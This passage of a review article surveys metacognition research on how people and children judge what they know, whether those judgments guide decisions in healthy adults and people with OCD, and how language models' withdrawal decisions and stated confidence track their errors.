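Two lines of research suggest that people infer what they know from indirect clues, which are usually good. If people could check directly whether an answer was in memory, misleading questions shouldn't fool them so badly.

People judge whether they know an answer partly by how familiar the question seems. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, showed people arithmetic problems such as 24 × 36 and repeated some of them many times. For each problem, people had less than 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and calculating it. Choosing retrieval earned more money, but only if they then gave the right answer quickly. Nobody can calculate 24 × 36 in 850 milliseconds, so the choice reflects a very fast feeling of knowing.

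The crucial trials paired familiar numbers with a different operation. Someone who had often seen 24 + 36 might be given 24 × 36, a problem they had never practised. Whether people chose to retrieve an answer depended on how often they had seen the numbers, not on whether they knew the answer. The early feeling of knowing therefore didn't come from partly retrieving the answer.

Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, separated the same two influences using word pairs. Some participants had to generate the second word of a pair themselves, while others only read it. Generating the word made people more likely to recall it but had no effect on their feeling of knowing. Participants had also seen half of the first words, the cues, in an earlier task where they rated how pleasant the words were. Seeing a cue earlier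 raised the feeling of knowing but had no effect on recall.

The second clue is how much comes to mind when people search their memory. According to Koriat's accessibility account, people have no separate monitor and judge whether they know something from whatever the search brings up, such as a first letter, a related name or a vague association. They can't reliably tell which of these details are correct, so wrong details also strengthen the feeling of knowing.

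He tested this in 1993 with 30 Hebrew-speaking students and 40 strings of four English consonants, such as TLBN. Each string appeared for one second. The students spent most of the next 18 seconds naming the ink colours of words, then reported as many letters as they could. They earned a point for each correct letter but nothing on that trial if any letter was wrong. They then rated their chance of recognising the string and tried to pick it out from eight options.

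The more letters students reported, the more confident they were of recognising the string. Their average rating was 18% when they reported no letters, 40% when they reported two and 88% when they reported all four. To isolate the effect of wrong letters, Koriat compared trials that had the same number of right letters but different numbers of wrong ones. More wrong letters went with higher confidence in 19 of 20 comparisons, but with worse recognition in 15 of 19. For example, compared with a student who remembers only T and L, one who also wrongly remembers K feels surer of recognising the string but is less likely to recognise it.

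On two trials, different students reported the entire string from the trial before. Every letter was wrong, and their ratings averaged 90%.

The feeling of knowing still predicted recognition because 89% of the letters that students reported were right. When most of what comes to mind is correct, the amount that comes to mind is a good sign of knowledge. This also explains why students with better memories had better monitoring. Gamma averaged .67 among those who recognised more than 70% of the strings and .40 among the rest. A more knowledgeable group can therefore have better monitoring without being better at introspection.

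Students had some sense of when they were wrong. When they reported four letters, their ratings averaged 89% if all four were correct and 82% if some were wrong. Koriat attributes this difference to correct letters coming to mind more easily. He cautions that the task was artificial and that most of the evidence is correlational.

A later study by Koriat (1995) sorted general-knowledge questions by how often they brought an answer to mind and how often that answer was right. Questions that brought more answers to mind produced stronger feelings of knowing, whether or not people could later recognise the right answer. The feeling predicted recognition when most of the answers that came to mind were correct, but when most were wrong it had no relation to recognition or even a negative one. This is hard to reconcile with a modified version of Hart's account, in which people combine a direct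 reading of memory with these other clues, because an accurate memory directory should have kept the relation positive. Koriat and Goldsmith took their misleading questions from these results.

The two clues are compatible. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001) propose in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* that familiarity acts first. In their model, people search their memory if a question seems familiar enough, and what comes to mind then affects their feeling of knowing. If someone asks about a country you have barely heard of, you probably won't search for long, so few details will come to mind to influence that feeling.

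### Choosing what to study again

A close match between confidence and decisions doesn't prove that one causes the other. The speed with which an answer comes to mind might separately raise a person's confidence and make them more likely to give that answer. A better test changes people's confidence without changing their memory and checks whether their decisions change too.

In *Evidence That Judgments of Learning Are Causally Related to Study Choice*, Metcalfe and Finn (2008) tested whether people's judgments of how well they have learned something affect what they choose to study. People studied word pairs in two rounds. Some pairs appeared once in the first round and three times in the second, and others appeared three times and then once. By the end, people could recall both kinds equally well, but their judgments still reflected how they had done in the first round, so they rated the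 pairs with only one early presentation as less well learned. They also chose to restudy those pairs more often.

Their choices thus followed a mistaken impression of their memory rather than what they could actually remember. Remembering that they had failed on a pair could have led people both to rate it lower and to choose it again, without the rating affecting the choice. Even then, their mistaken sense of what they knew would still have guided their choices.

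People's choices about what to study seem to follow their judgments less closely than their decisions to answer do. In the second experiment of *Limited cue integration in metacognitive control decisions* (Schulz, Bröder and colleagues, 2026), people studied 60 words, half of them common and half rare. Half the words of each kind were in ordinary type and the rest in aLtErNaTiNg capitals. One group of 54 people rated their chance of recalling each word, and another group of 58 chose about 30 words to restudy. The experiment used separate groups so that people wouldn't feel obliged to match their choices to their ratings.

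| | Common words | Rare words | Ordinary type | Alternating capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rated chance of recall | 50% | 27% | 41% | 36% |
| Share chosen for restudy | 44% | 56% | 51% | 49% |

People who rated the words judged rare ones much harder to remember, but people who chose words to restudy picked rare ones only slightly more often. The difference in choices was small partly because people had opposite preferences. By the study's measure of individual effects, 36 people favoured rare words for restudy and 19 favoured common ones. These 19 probably did not find rare words easier, since 53 of the 54 people who gave ratings rated common words as easier to remember on average. The typeface affected the ratings but had no reliable overall effect on the choices.

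The 19 may have had a sensible strategy. Schulz and colleagues note that learners who are short of time often do better by studying material just within their reach than by struggling with the hardest items. People may also want to save effort, or may underestimate how much another look would help. Comparing ratings with choices is also a weakness, because a yes-or-no choice carries less information than a rating from 0 to 100, which by itself makes effects on choices look smaller. And since no one did both tasks, the experiment can't show whether individuals departed from their own judgments.

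### When effort changes the judgment

Decisions can also affect monitoring. *Easy Comes, Easy Goes?* (Koriat, 2008) describes people who studied items for as long as they liked. They were less likely to recall the items they had spent more time on, because those were harder. They treated the time they had chosen to spend on an item as evidence of its difficulty, and predicted worse recall for items that had taken more effort.

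The link between effort and confidence also depends on why people make the effort. Koriat, Ma'ayan and Nussinson (2006), in *The Intricate Relationships Between Monitoring and Control in Metacognition*, offered larger rewards for remembering some items than others. People spent more time on the valuable items and were more confident of recalling them. Among items of equal value, however, they were less confident about the ones they spent more time on. A student may likewise feel less confident after spending an hour on a page because it is confusing, but more confident if the hour was spent because the page counts double in the exam.

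This makes correlations between confidence and behaviour hard to interpret, because a person might feel less sure of an answer *because* they decided to search longer for it. Koriat and Goldsmith's second experiment partly addresses this problem, since the basic pattern on ordinary questions was the same whether people rated their confidence before or after deciding which answers to give.

### Vaguer answers and asking for help

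People who doubt an answer can also make it less precise, like a witness who says "around 6 feet". Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002), in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, proposed that people give the most precise answer that meets their report criterion. For example, someone who requires at least 70% confidence would give the decade of a treaty if they were 80% sure of the decade but only 30% sure of the year.

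This rule can produce absurdly vague answers. Someone who knows almost nothing about the treaty might need to say "between 1700 and 1950" to be 70% sure. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, found that people who knew little often gave a more informative answer instead, even though it fell short of their own standard of confidence. Ackerman and Goldsmith propose that people have a second criterion, a minimum of informativeness, which can conflict with the confidence criterion. People could avoid the conflict by answering "I don't know" when that option was available.

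Here healthy adults give answers they consider doubtful. Their control still works, because they are weighing a social penalty that the simple model leaves out, like the person who finds it humiliating to say "I don't know". But an observer who saw only the answers would think they were surer than they are.

People who are unsure of an answer can also ask for help. Undorf, Livneh and Ackerman (2021), in *Metacognitive control processes in question answering*, let one group choose between answering and seeking help, and another between answering and saying "I don't know". Confidence was less closely related to seeking help than to saying "I don't know". One plausible reason is that people may ask out of curiosity when they are fairly sure, or avoid asking when they don't know the answer because it is embarrassing or slow. Requests for help are therefore a less direct measure of doubt than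 "I don't know".

### Is monitoring the usual weak point?

When healthy adults answer factual questions for money under clear rules, monitoring seems to be the main limit on how well they do. In Koriat and Goldsmith's first experiment, people who took the recall test could produce the right answer to about 47 of every 100 questions. With perfect monitoring, they could have given only those answers and earned about 47 shekels. Under the equal penalty, they gave 38 right answers and about 12 wrong ones, which would earn about 26 shekels. Better control might have recovered some of the difference, but Koriat and Goldsmith report that people were relatively good at choosing the criterion that would earn the most, given their confidence in their answers.

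Koriat and Goldsmith chose the misleading questions because they fool people, so the results show how large the problem can get but not how common it is. In ordinary life most of what comes to mind is probably right, at least on familiar subjects, so following one's confidence works well. People also have few alternatives. Someone who is 80% sure that Mozart wrote the "Unfinished Symphony" has no sign that their confidence is unreliable on this question, and if they rejected every answer they felt that sure of, they would reject many right ones.

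The evidence that monitoring is at fault is weaker for study choices and requests for help, because goals, effort and embarrassment also influence what people do. But a weak link between people's judgments of what they know and their choices doesn't show that control is faulty. To tell whether it is, researchers would need to know what each person was trying to achieve. Experiments on restudying and help-seeking usually establish this less firmly than experiments that pay people for each right answer and fine them for each wrong one.

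## Children and patients in whom monitoring and control come apart

Healthy adults mostly give the answers they feel sure of and withhold the rest, so their mistakes usually come from misplaced confidence. Psychologists have looked in other groups for people who judge well but don't act on the judgment. Children are one candidate, because monitoring and control may mature at different ages. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) are another, because they feel driven to repeat actions such as washing their hands even though they recognise that the repetition is excessive.

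### Children who judge well and choose at random

Metcalfe and Finn (2013) ran six experiments with third and fifth graders, roughly eight to eleven years old. In the first three, the children studied material and later judged how well they would remember each item, without seeing the answer. They used either a sliding scale or a choice between "know" and "don't know". Both age groups were excellent at telling the items they would remember from the ones they wouldn't.

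In the other three experiments, the children made these judgments and then chose which items to study again. The third graders chose at random. The fifth graders showed some tendency to pick the items they had rated lowest, but this didn't consistently improve their memory.

Metcalfe and Finn also tested whether better choices would have improved the children's recall. They let some of the children's choices stand and overrode others. In one experiment, children remembered no more when they got the items they had chosen than when they did not. In the next two, a computer chose the items using a theory that favours material just within a learner's reach, and the children's recall improved.

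Random choices show that the third graders' decisions didn't follow their judgments, but not why. A nine-year-old may know that she hasn't learned a word but not realise that restudying it would help more than rereading one she likes. Her control would then be weak because she lacks a strategy. An average can also hide opposite habits, as it did among the adults in Schulz and colleagues' experiment, some of whom preferred to restudy easy words. If half the third graders chose their weakest items and half chose their strongest, the group's choices would seem random even though every child was using their judgments.

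Hembacher and Ghetti (2013) found a similar age difference with a task closer to withholding answers. Selmeczy, Kazemi and Ghetti, in *Developmental Differences in Subjective Recollection and Its Role in Decision Making*, describe how children aged 6 to 10 took a memory test and selected which answers should count towards a reward. At all these ages, children tended to say they remembered something specifically when they could report accurate details about it. Only the 9- and 10-year-olds used that feeling of remembering to select answers.

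### Simpler decisions

Even preschoolers can act on their confidence if the decision is easy enough. In another experiment by Hembacher and Ghetti (2014), preschoolers picked one of two answers and then put it in a reward box or a discard box, and their sorting followed their confidence. The older children in the 2013 study had instead selected a limited set of answers to submit.

Selmeczy and colleagues point to a similar contrast in work by Roebers and others. Six-year-olds became more accurate when they received a token for each correct answer, but they struggled to go back over a finished test and cross out answers that might be wrong.

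Sorting answers one at a time fits Koriat and Goldsmith's model well, because the child only has to decide whether each answer is good enough. Limiting how many answers she may keep makes the decision much harder. If she may keep ten out of 40 and has already kept nine when a fairly good one comes up, she has to remember how many places are left and guess whether something better is coming. She might fail at this even if she knows exactly how sure she is of each answer.

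Selmeczy and colleagues tested the effect of such a limit directly. In their first experiment, 41 children aged 6 or 7, 38 aged 9 or 10, and 40 young adults saw pictures of common objects. On each test trial, they saw two pictures and chose the one they had seen before. They said whether they specifically remembered it or only found it familiar. They then put their answer in a treasure box, where it counted towards a reward, or in a trash can.

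In some trials, a child might choose between the apple she had seen and a different apple. In others, she might choose from a mixed pair, such as the apple she had seen and a new butterfly, when she had also seen another butterfly earlier. Participants made more mistakes on the mixed pairs, probably because a general memory of apples and butterflies seemed good enough and they paid less attention to details. Yet they claimed to remember more often on these pairs and put more of those answers in the treasure box. Each of these differences was roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation.

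The mixed pairs therefore worked somewhat like Koriat and Goldsmith's misleading questions. People felt that they remembered more when they were less accurate, and their choices followed that feeling. On average, this was true even of the youngest children, which is evidence of working control in an age group that had seemed to lack it. But an average across trials doesn't show how closely each decision followed the feeling.

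In a second experiment, with 52 participants, Selmeczy and colleagues limited how many answers people could select, and the pattern disappeared in the 6- and 7-year-olds. It returned in a third experiment, also with 52 participants, where the task required counting the selections. Keeping count therefore doesn't seem to have been the main difficulty.

The limit may have affected both monitoring and control. The lost pattern included the children's claims to remember as well as their selections, and Selmeczy and colleagues had suggested that a demanding decision could also make children less sensitive to the clues behind their feeling of remembering.

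These results weaken the claim that young children have good monitoring and poor control. A single mental resource that grows with age could explain much of the evidence, if judging one answer uses little of it and choosing the best 10 out of 40 uses much more.

### Patients who follow the latest result

Vaghi, Luyckx and colleagues (2017), in *Compulsivity Reveals a Novel Dissociation between Action and Confidence*, looked for a split between confidence and action in 24 patients with OCD and 25 people without it. The two groups were similar in age, gender balance and estimated verbal IQ.

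The task was a computer game with 300 trials. On each trial, the player placed a bucket on the edge of a large circle to catch a particle that would fly out from the centre. Before seeing the particle, the player rated from 1 to 100 how likely the bucket was to catch it. A catch earned ten points and a miss lost ten.

Particles usually landed around the same point on the circle, scattered randomly with a standard deviation of 12 degrees. On each trial, that point had a one-in-eight chance of jumping somewhere else on the circle. A good player moves the bucket a long way after a jump but otherwise mostly ignores the scatter and relies on the average of recent landings.

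Vaghi and colleagues measured each player's learning rate, which is the fraction of the gap between the bucket and the particle that the player closed with the next placement. If the bucket was at 100 degrees, the particle landed at 120 and the player moved the bucket to 110, the learning rate was 0.5. It averaged 0.52 in patients and 0.31 in controls. Patients moved the bucket further than controls did after small, medium and large errors. Some patients always moved it to where the last particle had landed.

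The patients' confidence, like the controls', dropped after a jump and recovered as more particles landed around the new place. It also rose and fell much like the confidence of a computer model that learns almost as well as possible from the same particles. The patients therefore seemed to know when the landing place had become predictable, but they kept chasing the latest particle.

Vaghi and colleagues tested how well changes in a person's confidence predicted how far that person moved the bucket. The coefficient averaged 0.05 in patients and 0.12 in controls. It tended to be lower in patients with more severe symptoms (a correlation of −.43).

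Vaghi and colleagues conclude that beliefs about the environment influence actions and confidence in parallel, so actions can go wrong while confidence stays accurate. In many second-order accounts, by contrast, a separate evaluation may lose information that was used to make the choice. Here, the patients' confidence seems to have reflected information that was lost in their choices.

The similar confidence curves make the case for sound monitoring look stronger than it is, partly because the study was small. With about 25 people in each group, it would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation more than half the time. The statistical model also explained only 15% of the variation in confidence for the typical control and 11% for the typical patient, compared with over 80% of the variation in bucket movements in both groups. A fault in the unexplained part of the patients' confidence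 would be hard to detect.

It is also unclear whether patients knew how well they were placing the bucket, which was 36 degrees wide. During a long stable period, a player who centres it on the true average will catch about 87% of particles. A player who always moves it to the last landing place will catch about 71%, and so should be less confident. Vaghi and colleagues standardised each person's ratings, so these comparisons show how confidence changed during the game but not whether its level suited that person's performance. They acknowledge that the patients' confidence did not track their actions. The patients may have monitored the particles well but their own chances of success less well.

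Chasing the last particle may not have cost most patients much, either. In a stable period, a player with a fixed learning rate of 0.52 would catch about 80% of particles, compared with about 83% for a player with a rate of 0.31. The faster learner would also recover sooner after a jump. With at most £5 to win in the whole game, some patients may have preferred to make a correction that felt right. (Medication is another possible influence, since 16 of the 24 took antidepressants. The dose wasn't related to the learning rate, but there were too few patients to compare those on medication with those off it.)

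### The dispute over compulsivity

A weak link between confidence and action can come from a fault in either one. A person may ignore accurate confidence, or may act sensibly on the evidence but give uninformative confidence ratings.

Seow and Gillan (2020), in *Transdiagnostic Phenotyping Reveals a Host of Metacognitive Deficits Implicated in Compulsivity*, had 437 people in the United States play an online version of the same game. The participants filled in nine questionnaires about symptoms of OCD, depression, anxiety, alcohol addiction and other problems, but were not recruited as patients.

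People with more OCD symptoms showed a weaker link between confidence and bucket movements. An increase of one standard deviation in symptoms weakened it by about 15%. But the result wasn't specific to OCD, since all nine questionnaires showed a relationship in the same direction, and six of those relationships remained reliable after correction for multiple tests.

Seow and Gillan regrouped the individual questions into three broader dimensions: anxious-depression, social withdrawal, and compulsive behaviour and intrusive thought. Only the last, usually shortened to compulsivity, was associated with a weaker link between confidence and action. More compulsive people adjusted the bucket's position normally, but their confidence was about seven points higher on the 100-point scale for each standard deviation of compulsivity. Their confidence also responded less to surprising landings, to uncertainty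 about the landing place, and to whether they had caught the last particle.

The link between confidence and action was weaker in both studies, but the explanations differ. Vaghi and colleagues found normal confidence and abnormal actions, whereas Seow and Gillan found abnormal confidence and normal actions.

Seow and Gillan suggest that anxiety and depression could explain part of the disagreement. In their sample, anxious-depression was associated with lower confidence, and many people with OCD are anxious or depressed. That lower confidence could have cancelled out overconfidence among Vaghi and colleagues' patients. Seow and Gillan also adjusted for age, gender and IQ. Without that adjustment, compulsivity had some modest associations with bucket movements, similar to the earlier result.

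*Differences in metacognitive functioning between obsessive–compulsive disorder patients and highly compulsive individuals* (Hoven, Rouault and colleagues, 2023) has since cast doubt on the masking explanation. The study compared 40 patients with OCD, 40 healthy people, and 40 people from the general population whose OCD questionnaire scores matched the patients'. None of the patients took psychiatric medication or had another psychiatric diagnosis. Participants judged which of two boxes contained more dots and rated their confidence on half the trials.

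The patients were less confident than the healthy group, while the highly compulsive people from the general population were overconfident. They were also worse than the patients at telling their right choices from their wrong ones. Milder anxiety or depression could still have lowered the patients' confidence. But people who report many symptoms in an online study don't seem to be mild cases of OCD, at least in how they judge themselves. So it is risky to use Seow and Gillan's sample to correct conclusions about patients.

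Earlier work on people without a diagnosis gave no clear answer about confidence either. The review *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry* identified 13 such studies of obsessive-compulsive tendencies. Two found lower confidence when participants judged their own muscle tension, and several others found no difference in average confidence. In *Metacognitive impairments extend perceptual decision making weaknesses in compulsivity*, Hauser, Allen and colleagues (2017) had people detect motion on a screen. Highly compulsive participants were worse at telling their correct judgments from their errors, even after accounting for how well they did the task. This is evidence against intact monitoring, though the participants were again not patients.

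The weaker link has been hard to reproduce. Loosen, Seow and Hauser (2024), in *Consistency within change*, had 219 people in the United Kingdom play the bucket game twice, nearly three months apart on average. OCD symptoms had essentially no correlation with the strength of the link (−.004). They were also unrelated to average confidence, the size of people's bucket movements and the learning rate.

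Loosen and colleagues found a likely reason why studies of this link disagree. The strength of a person's link was fairly consistent within one session but not between the two sessions, where its test–retest reliability was .43 (1 would be perfect agreement). Confidence and learning rate were mostly more stable. If the link varies this much within a person, it will be hard to relate to a lasting trait. For example, a true correlation of .30 between symptoms and the typical strength of a person's link would appear as about .20 when the link is measured in a single session.

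With 219 people, Loosen and colleagues should usually detect an observed correlation of .20, so their result counts against a relationship of that size but can't rule out a smaller one. They also used scores from an OCD questionnaire rather than Seow and Gillan's compulsivity dimension, and collected their data during the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have changed how people answered questions about washing and contamination. Removing the questions most affected by the pandemic made no difference.

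Loosen and colleagues didn't test patients, so this doesn't directly overturn Vaghi and colleagues' result. But that result depends on a small sample and a measure that now looks unstable. It is still possible that people with OCD ignore accurate confidence more than other people do, but we don't know whether this happens reliably or extends beyond one game.

### Overconfidence that still guides decisions

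In the reverse dissociation, monitoring is poor but decisions still follow confidence. Boldt, Fox and colleagues (2025) provide a partial example in *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting*. They tested whether 600 people recruited online would rely on their own memory or use reminders, a decision fairly close to choosing whether to ask for help.

Participants dragged numbered circles out of a square in order. In each full trial, six of the circles were special and had to leave through a particular side. Participants could either remember the side or set a reminder by moving the circle towards it in advance. A special circle earned ten points if they relied on memory and two to nine if they used reminders. The number of points earned with reminders changed from trial to trial, and participants chose between memory and reminders each time.

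The best choice depends on how much reminders improve a person's accuracy. On average, people got 59% of the special circles right without reminders and 96% with them. Someone with those scores would earn about 5.9 points per circle from memory, so they would earn more with reminders whenever the offer was above about 6.2 points. Boldt and colleagues calculated this threshold for each participant and compared it with the offer at which the participant actually switched.

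Before learning about the reminders, participants had also predicted how many special circles they would remember. On average, they chose reminders somewhat more readily than was best for them. This tendency was weaker in more compulsive people, who were also more confident relative to their actual memory. Their higher confidence explained about a fifth of the difference in reminder use. Boldt and colleagues suggest that perfectionism, or a wish to manage without help, may explain some of the rest.

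In the sample as a whole, people who were more confident relative to their actual memory used fewer reminders. Boldt and colleagues did not detect a weaker relationship among compulsive people, although they had predicted one. They also mention two recent studies with small groups of OCD patients that found no weakening of the link between confidence and action.

However, this result does not yet show that control was spared. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out even a weakening as large as the one Seow and Gillan had found, and Boldt and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have been too small for this question. They also asked for confidence only once, so they could test whether generally confident people used fewer reminders, but not control sensitivity, which is how closely an individual's decisions follow changes in confidence from one trial to the next.

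The evidence of poor monitoring was also limited. Compulsive people rated their memory more highly relative to their performance, but the study didn't test their discrimination, meaning whether they could tell which circles they would forget.

The table compares the four studies that measured both confidence and action.

| Study | People | Confidence | Action | Link between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
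| Vaghi and colleagues, bucket game | 24 patients with OCD, 25 controls | Rose and fell as in controls | Patients followed the latest particle more | Weaker in patients |
| Seow and Gillan, bucket game | 437 people online | Higher and less responsive to evidence in compulsive people | No difference in bucket updating | Weaker in compulsive people |
| Loosen and colleagues, bucket game | 219 people online | Unrelated to OCD symptoms | Unrelated to OCD symptoms | Unrelated to OCD symptoms |
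| Boldt and colleagues, reminders | 600 people online | Higher relative to actual memory in compulsive people | Compulsive people leaned less towards reminders | No detectable weakening |

### Why these cases are not yet a double dissociation

In Seow and Gillan's study, compulsive people moved the bucket appropriately in response to the particles, but their movements were less closely related to their confidence. This result doesn't show spared control in the sense that matters here, which is using confidence to guide action. The first two rows therefore don't form a double dissociation, in which each function fails separately on the same task. Similarly, a doctor might make good treatment decisions from test results but report confidence that has little to do with those decisions. Their quality wouldn't show that she was using her confidence to make them.

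At most, the two studies suggest that either confidence or action can go wrong while the other still responds normally to evidence. That would fit Vaghi and colleagues' idea that the same beliefs inform both in parallel. Even this limited conclusion depends on comparing patients with people who only reported symptoms, and Hoven and colleagues found that such groups can differ in opposite directions.

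Metcalfe and Finn's third graders are the clearest example of monitoring with weak control, and Selmeczy and colleagues' mixed pairs are the clearest example of the reverse pattern. These can't be combined into a double dissociation either. The first task involved choosing what to restudy and the second involved choosing which answers to submit, so the difference between tasks could produce the contrast. On average, the mixed pairs also made nearly everyone's feeling of remembering misleading. The results therefore show that control can follow a false signal, but they don't identify a group whose monitoring is impaired in general.

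Differences in basic performance are another problem because they affect discrimination. Younger children usually remember less than older ones, and Seow and Gillan raise a similar concern about OCD. Many studies of patients' confidence in their memory did not match patients and controls on how much they remembered, so differences in confidence may partly reflect differences in memory. The dot and motion tasks usually control for this better.

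Other findings cover only monitoring or only control. Hoven and colleagues measured confidence but not whether people used it to decide what to do next. Loosen and colleagues mention an earlier study in which patients with schizophrenia tended to either hardly adjust after new evidence or adapt to it completely. That finding describes their actions but doesn't show whether they had accurate confidence and ignored it.

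The tasks also differ in how closely they resemble abstention. A player in the bucket game must place the bucket on every trial, even when unsure of the prediction, so the game is closer to forced report. Choosing what to restudy affects later learning but doesn't remove a wrong answer. People who use a reminder get help but still complete the task. Of the decisions described here, throwing an answer in the trash is closest to saying "I don't know". In that experiment, even 6- and 7-year-olds acted on their feeling of remembering when they could sort as many answers as they liked.

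## Behavioural tests of whether models' decisions track their errors

Selmeczy and colleagues let children throw doubtful answers in the trash. Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, analyses a test that gives language models a similar choice. Twenty models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek, answered 524 questions across six tasks. After each answer, the model had to choose whether to keep or withdraw it, and whether to bet that it was right.

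Five of the tasks, with 452 questions in all, offer two possible answers to each question. One question is whether 0.000999 or 0.00100 is larger. The model answers before it decides whether to withdraw, so researchers can see which answers it gave up, as they can when people go through forced report first.

### Keeping and withdrawing answers

The main measure is the withdrawal difference, which is the share of a model's wrong answers that it withdraws minus the share of its right answers that it withdraws. A model that withdraws 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones has a withdrawal difference of 30 points. A difference of zero means that the model's withdrawals have no relation to its errors.

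In Higham's terms, this measure is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, so it depends on the report criterion as well as on monitoring. Ben's difference is 55 points with a criterion of 75% but 20 points with a criterion of 25%.

Cacioli originally sorted the models into three profiles. Some kept nearly all their answers (blanket confidence), some withdrew nearly all of them (blanket withdrawal), and some withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones. The table gives corrected results for six models on the two-option questions.

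| Model | Wrong answers withdrawn | Right answers withdrawn | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.2% | about 4% | about 0 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 3.7% | 0.7% | 3.0 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | all 6 | 94.6% | too few errors to tell |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.1% | 2.8% | 6.3 points |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 48.3% | 37.8% | 10.5 points |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Instruct | 26.7% | 5.2% | 21.5 points |

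The first two models show blanket confidence and DeepSeek-R1 shows blanket withdrawal. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 nano don't fit any profile, because they show neither blanket pattern and their differences aren't reliably above zero. Qwen3 Next 80B Instruct is one of 15 models whose withdrawals measurably tracked their errors. Even these 15 models kept 40% to 90% of their wrong answers.

Some of these results are fragile because accurate models make few errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro made only 24 errors and kept 23 of them, but the true rate at which it keeps errors could be about 80%, which would not be blanket confidence. By Cacioli's standard, a model that keeps every wrong answer must make at least 35 errors before it can safely be labelled as having blanket confidence. When Cacioli repeatedly drew a random half of the questions, only six of the 20 models got the same classification at least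 90% of the time.

DeepSeek-R1 declined to answer 71 of the 72 questions in the sixth task, but the testing program recorded each refusal as a wrong answer that the model kept and bet on. As a result, the model's monitoring originally seemed backwards, as if it withdrew right answers and kept wrong ones.

### What an abstention rate leaves out

These results also show that one can learn little from a model's abstention and error rates. GPT-5.4 nano withdrew about 40% of its answers, which reduced its wrong answers from 19% of all questions to 10%. Someone who saw only the final rates might think the model was good at recognising what it didn't know.

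The model withdrew 180 answers, of which 138 were right and 42 were wrong. Of the answers it kept, 83% were right, compared with 81% of all its answers. Withdrawing the same number at random would have reduced its errors to about 12%.

DeepSeek-R1 had an even lower error rate on the answers it kept. It kept only 24 of 452, and all 24 were right. But nearly 99% of all 452 answers were right, so most random sets of 24 would also have contained no errors.

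Claude Sonnet 4.6's decisions tracked its errors better than Gemini 3.1 Pro's did. Cacioli ranked each model's answers by its decisions to keep them and bet on them. For Sonnet 4.6, the top half of the ranking was 96.9% correct, compared with 92.9% of all its answers. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the top half was 95.0% correct, compared with 94.7% overall. If each model abstained on the bottom half, it would be wrong on less than 3% of all questions.

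To judge whether a model abstains on the right questions, one therefore has to know what it would have answered, which a refusal hides.

### Is blanket confidence a failure of control?

The battery's main measure can't show that Gemini 3.1 Pro monitors its answers well but doesn't act on that monitoring, because keeping an answer is itself a control decision. As with Carla, the cause of the model's result could lie in its monitoring, its criterion or the link between them.

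Keeping every answer may also be sensible. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, the best criterion for keeping an answer is 50% confidence. A model that picks the likelier of two options should be at least 50% sure of every answer, so it should keep them all, however good its monitoring is. It has a reason to withdraw answers only if the penalty is larger than the reward, or if it finds new evidence against an answer after giving it.

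Betting doesn't solve the problem, since it is also a choice. DeepSeek-R1 both withdrew and bet on 37% of its right answers. If withdrawing showed doubt and betting showed confidence, these decisions would contradict each other. The model may respond to the word "withdraw" in a way that has little to do with doubt.

One of the battery's tasks does include a confidence rating. The model judges whether a claim is true, such as a statement about the speed of light, rates its confidence from 1 to 5, and then decides whether to keep its answer. One could use these ratings to check whether a model keeps the answers it rates as doubtful. But the models are classified only by their decisions to keep or withdraw answers, so the profiles still lack a separate measure of monitoring.

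*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) measured how well models' stated confidence distinguished their correct answers from their errors on a different set of questions. The 33 models, including the 20 from the battery, answered up to 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic and professional subjects, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. This discrimination, where 50% is chance, was 76.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 74.5% for Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking and 76.9% for DeepSeek-R1.

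The Gemma 3 models had the reverse pattern. The versions with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) all withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones in the battery, but the discrimination of their stated confidence on MMLU was only 49.8%, 50.5% and 56.5%, respectively. The smallest model gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 96% of the MMLU questions.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence is informative but its withdrawals are not, and Gemma 3 12B shows the reverse, which at first sight is a double dissociation. Across the 20 models, discrimination in the battery did not correlate with discrimination on MMLU.

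The two tests use different questions, however, and a model may detect its errors on one kind of question but not on another. Even within MMLU, discrimination averaged 75% on applied professional subjects such as law and medicine but 65.5% on formal reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence may have been lower for its wrong answers on MMLU but not for its 24 errors in the battery. Showing that it fails to act on low confidence would require confidence ratings and withdrawal decisions for the same answers, with enough wrong answers to compare.

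The Gemma results are also a reason not to treat stated confidence as a full measure of monitoring. If a model writes "100" every time, the number can't contain information about its errors, but its decisions to withdraw still can.

### Confidence crowded at the top

A rule that withheld every answer with a stated confidence below 50% would withhold very few answers from most of these models. The median model stated at least 90% confidence on 91% of its MMLU answers. Cacioli's screen classified 24 of the 33 models as showing blanket confidence at a cutoff of 50%, but 28 passed the screen at a cutoff of 90%.

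As with Carla's inflated confidence, a much higher cutoff makes these numbers useful. The screen is easy to pass, though. Gemma 3 12B passes at a cutoff of 95%, even though its confidence barely distinguishes its correct answers from its errors.

Discrimination can also improve without a model becoming better at doubting its answers. Cacioli compared successive models on questions that the earlier one had answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence. Discrimination rose from 56.5% for Gemma 3 27B to 77.1% for Gemma 4 31B. The newer model answered 83% of those questions correctly, which accounted for most of the improvement, but its confidence didn't fall reliably on the ones it still got wrong.

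Discrimination rose from 70.8% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 79.8% for Opus 4.5. The newer model corrected only 35% of the confident errors, and average confidence in the rest fell from 89% to 81%. This is better evidence of improved monitoring, although 81% is still far too high for answers that are all wrong.

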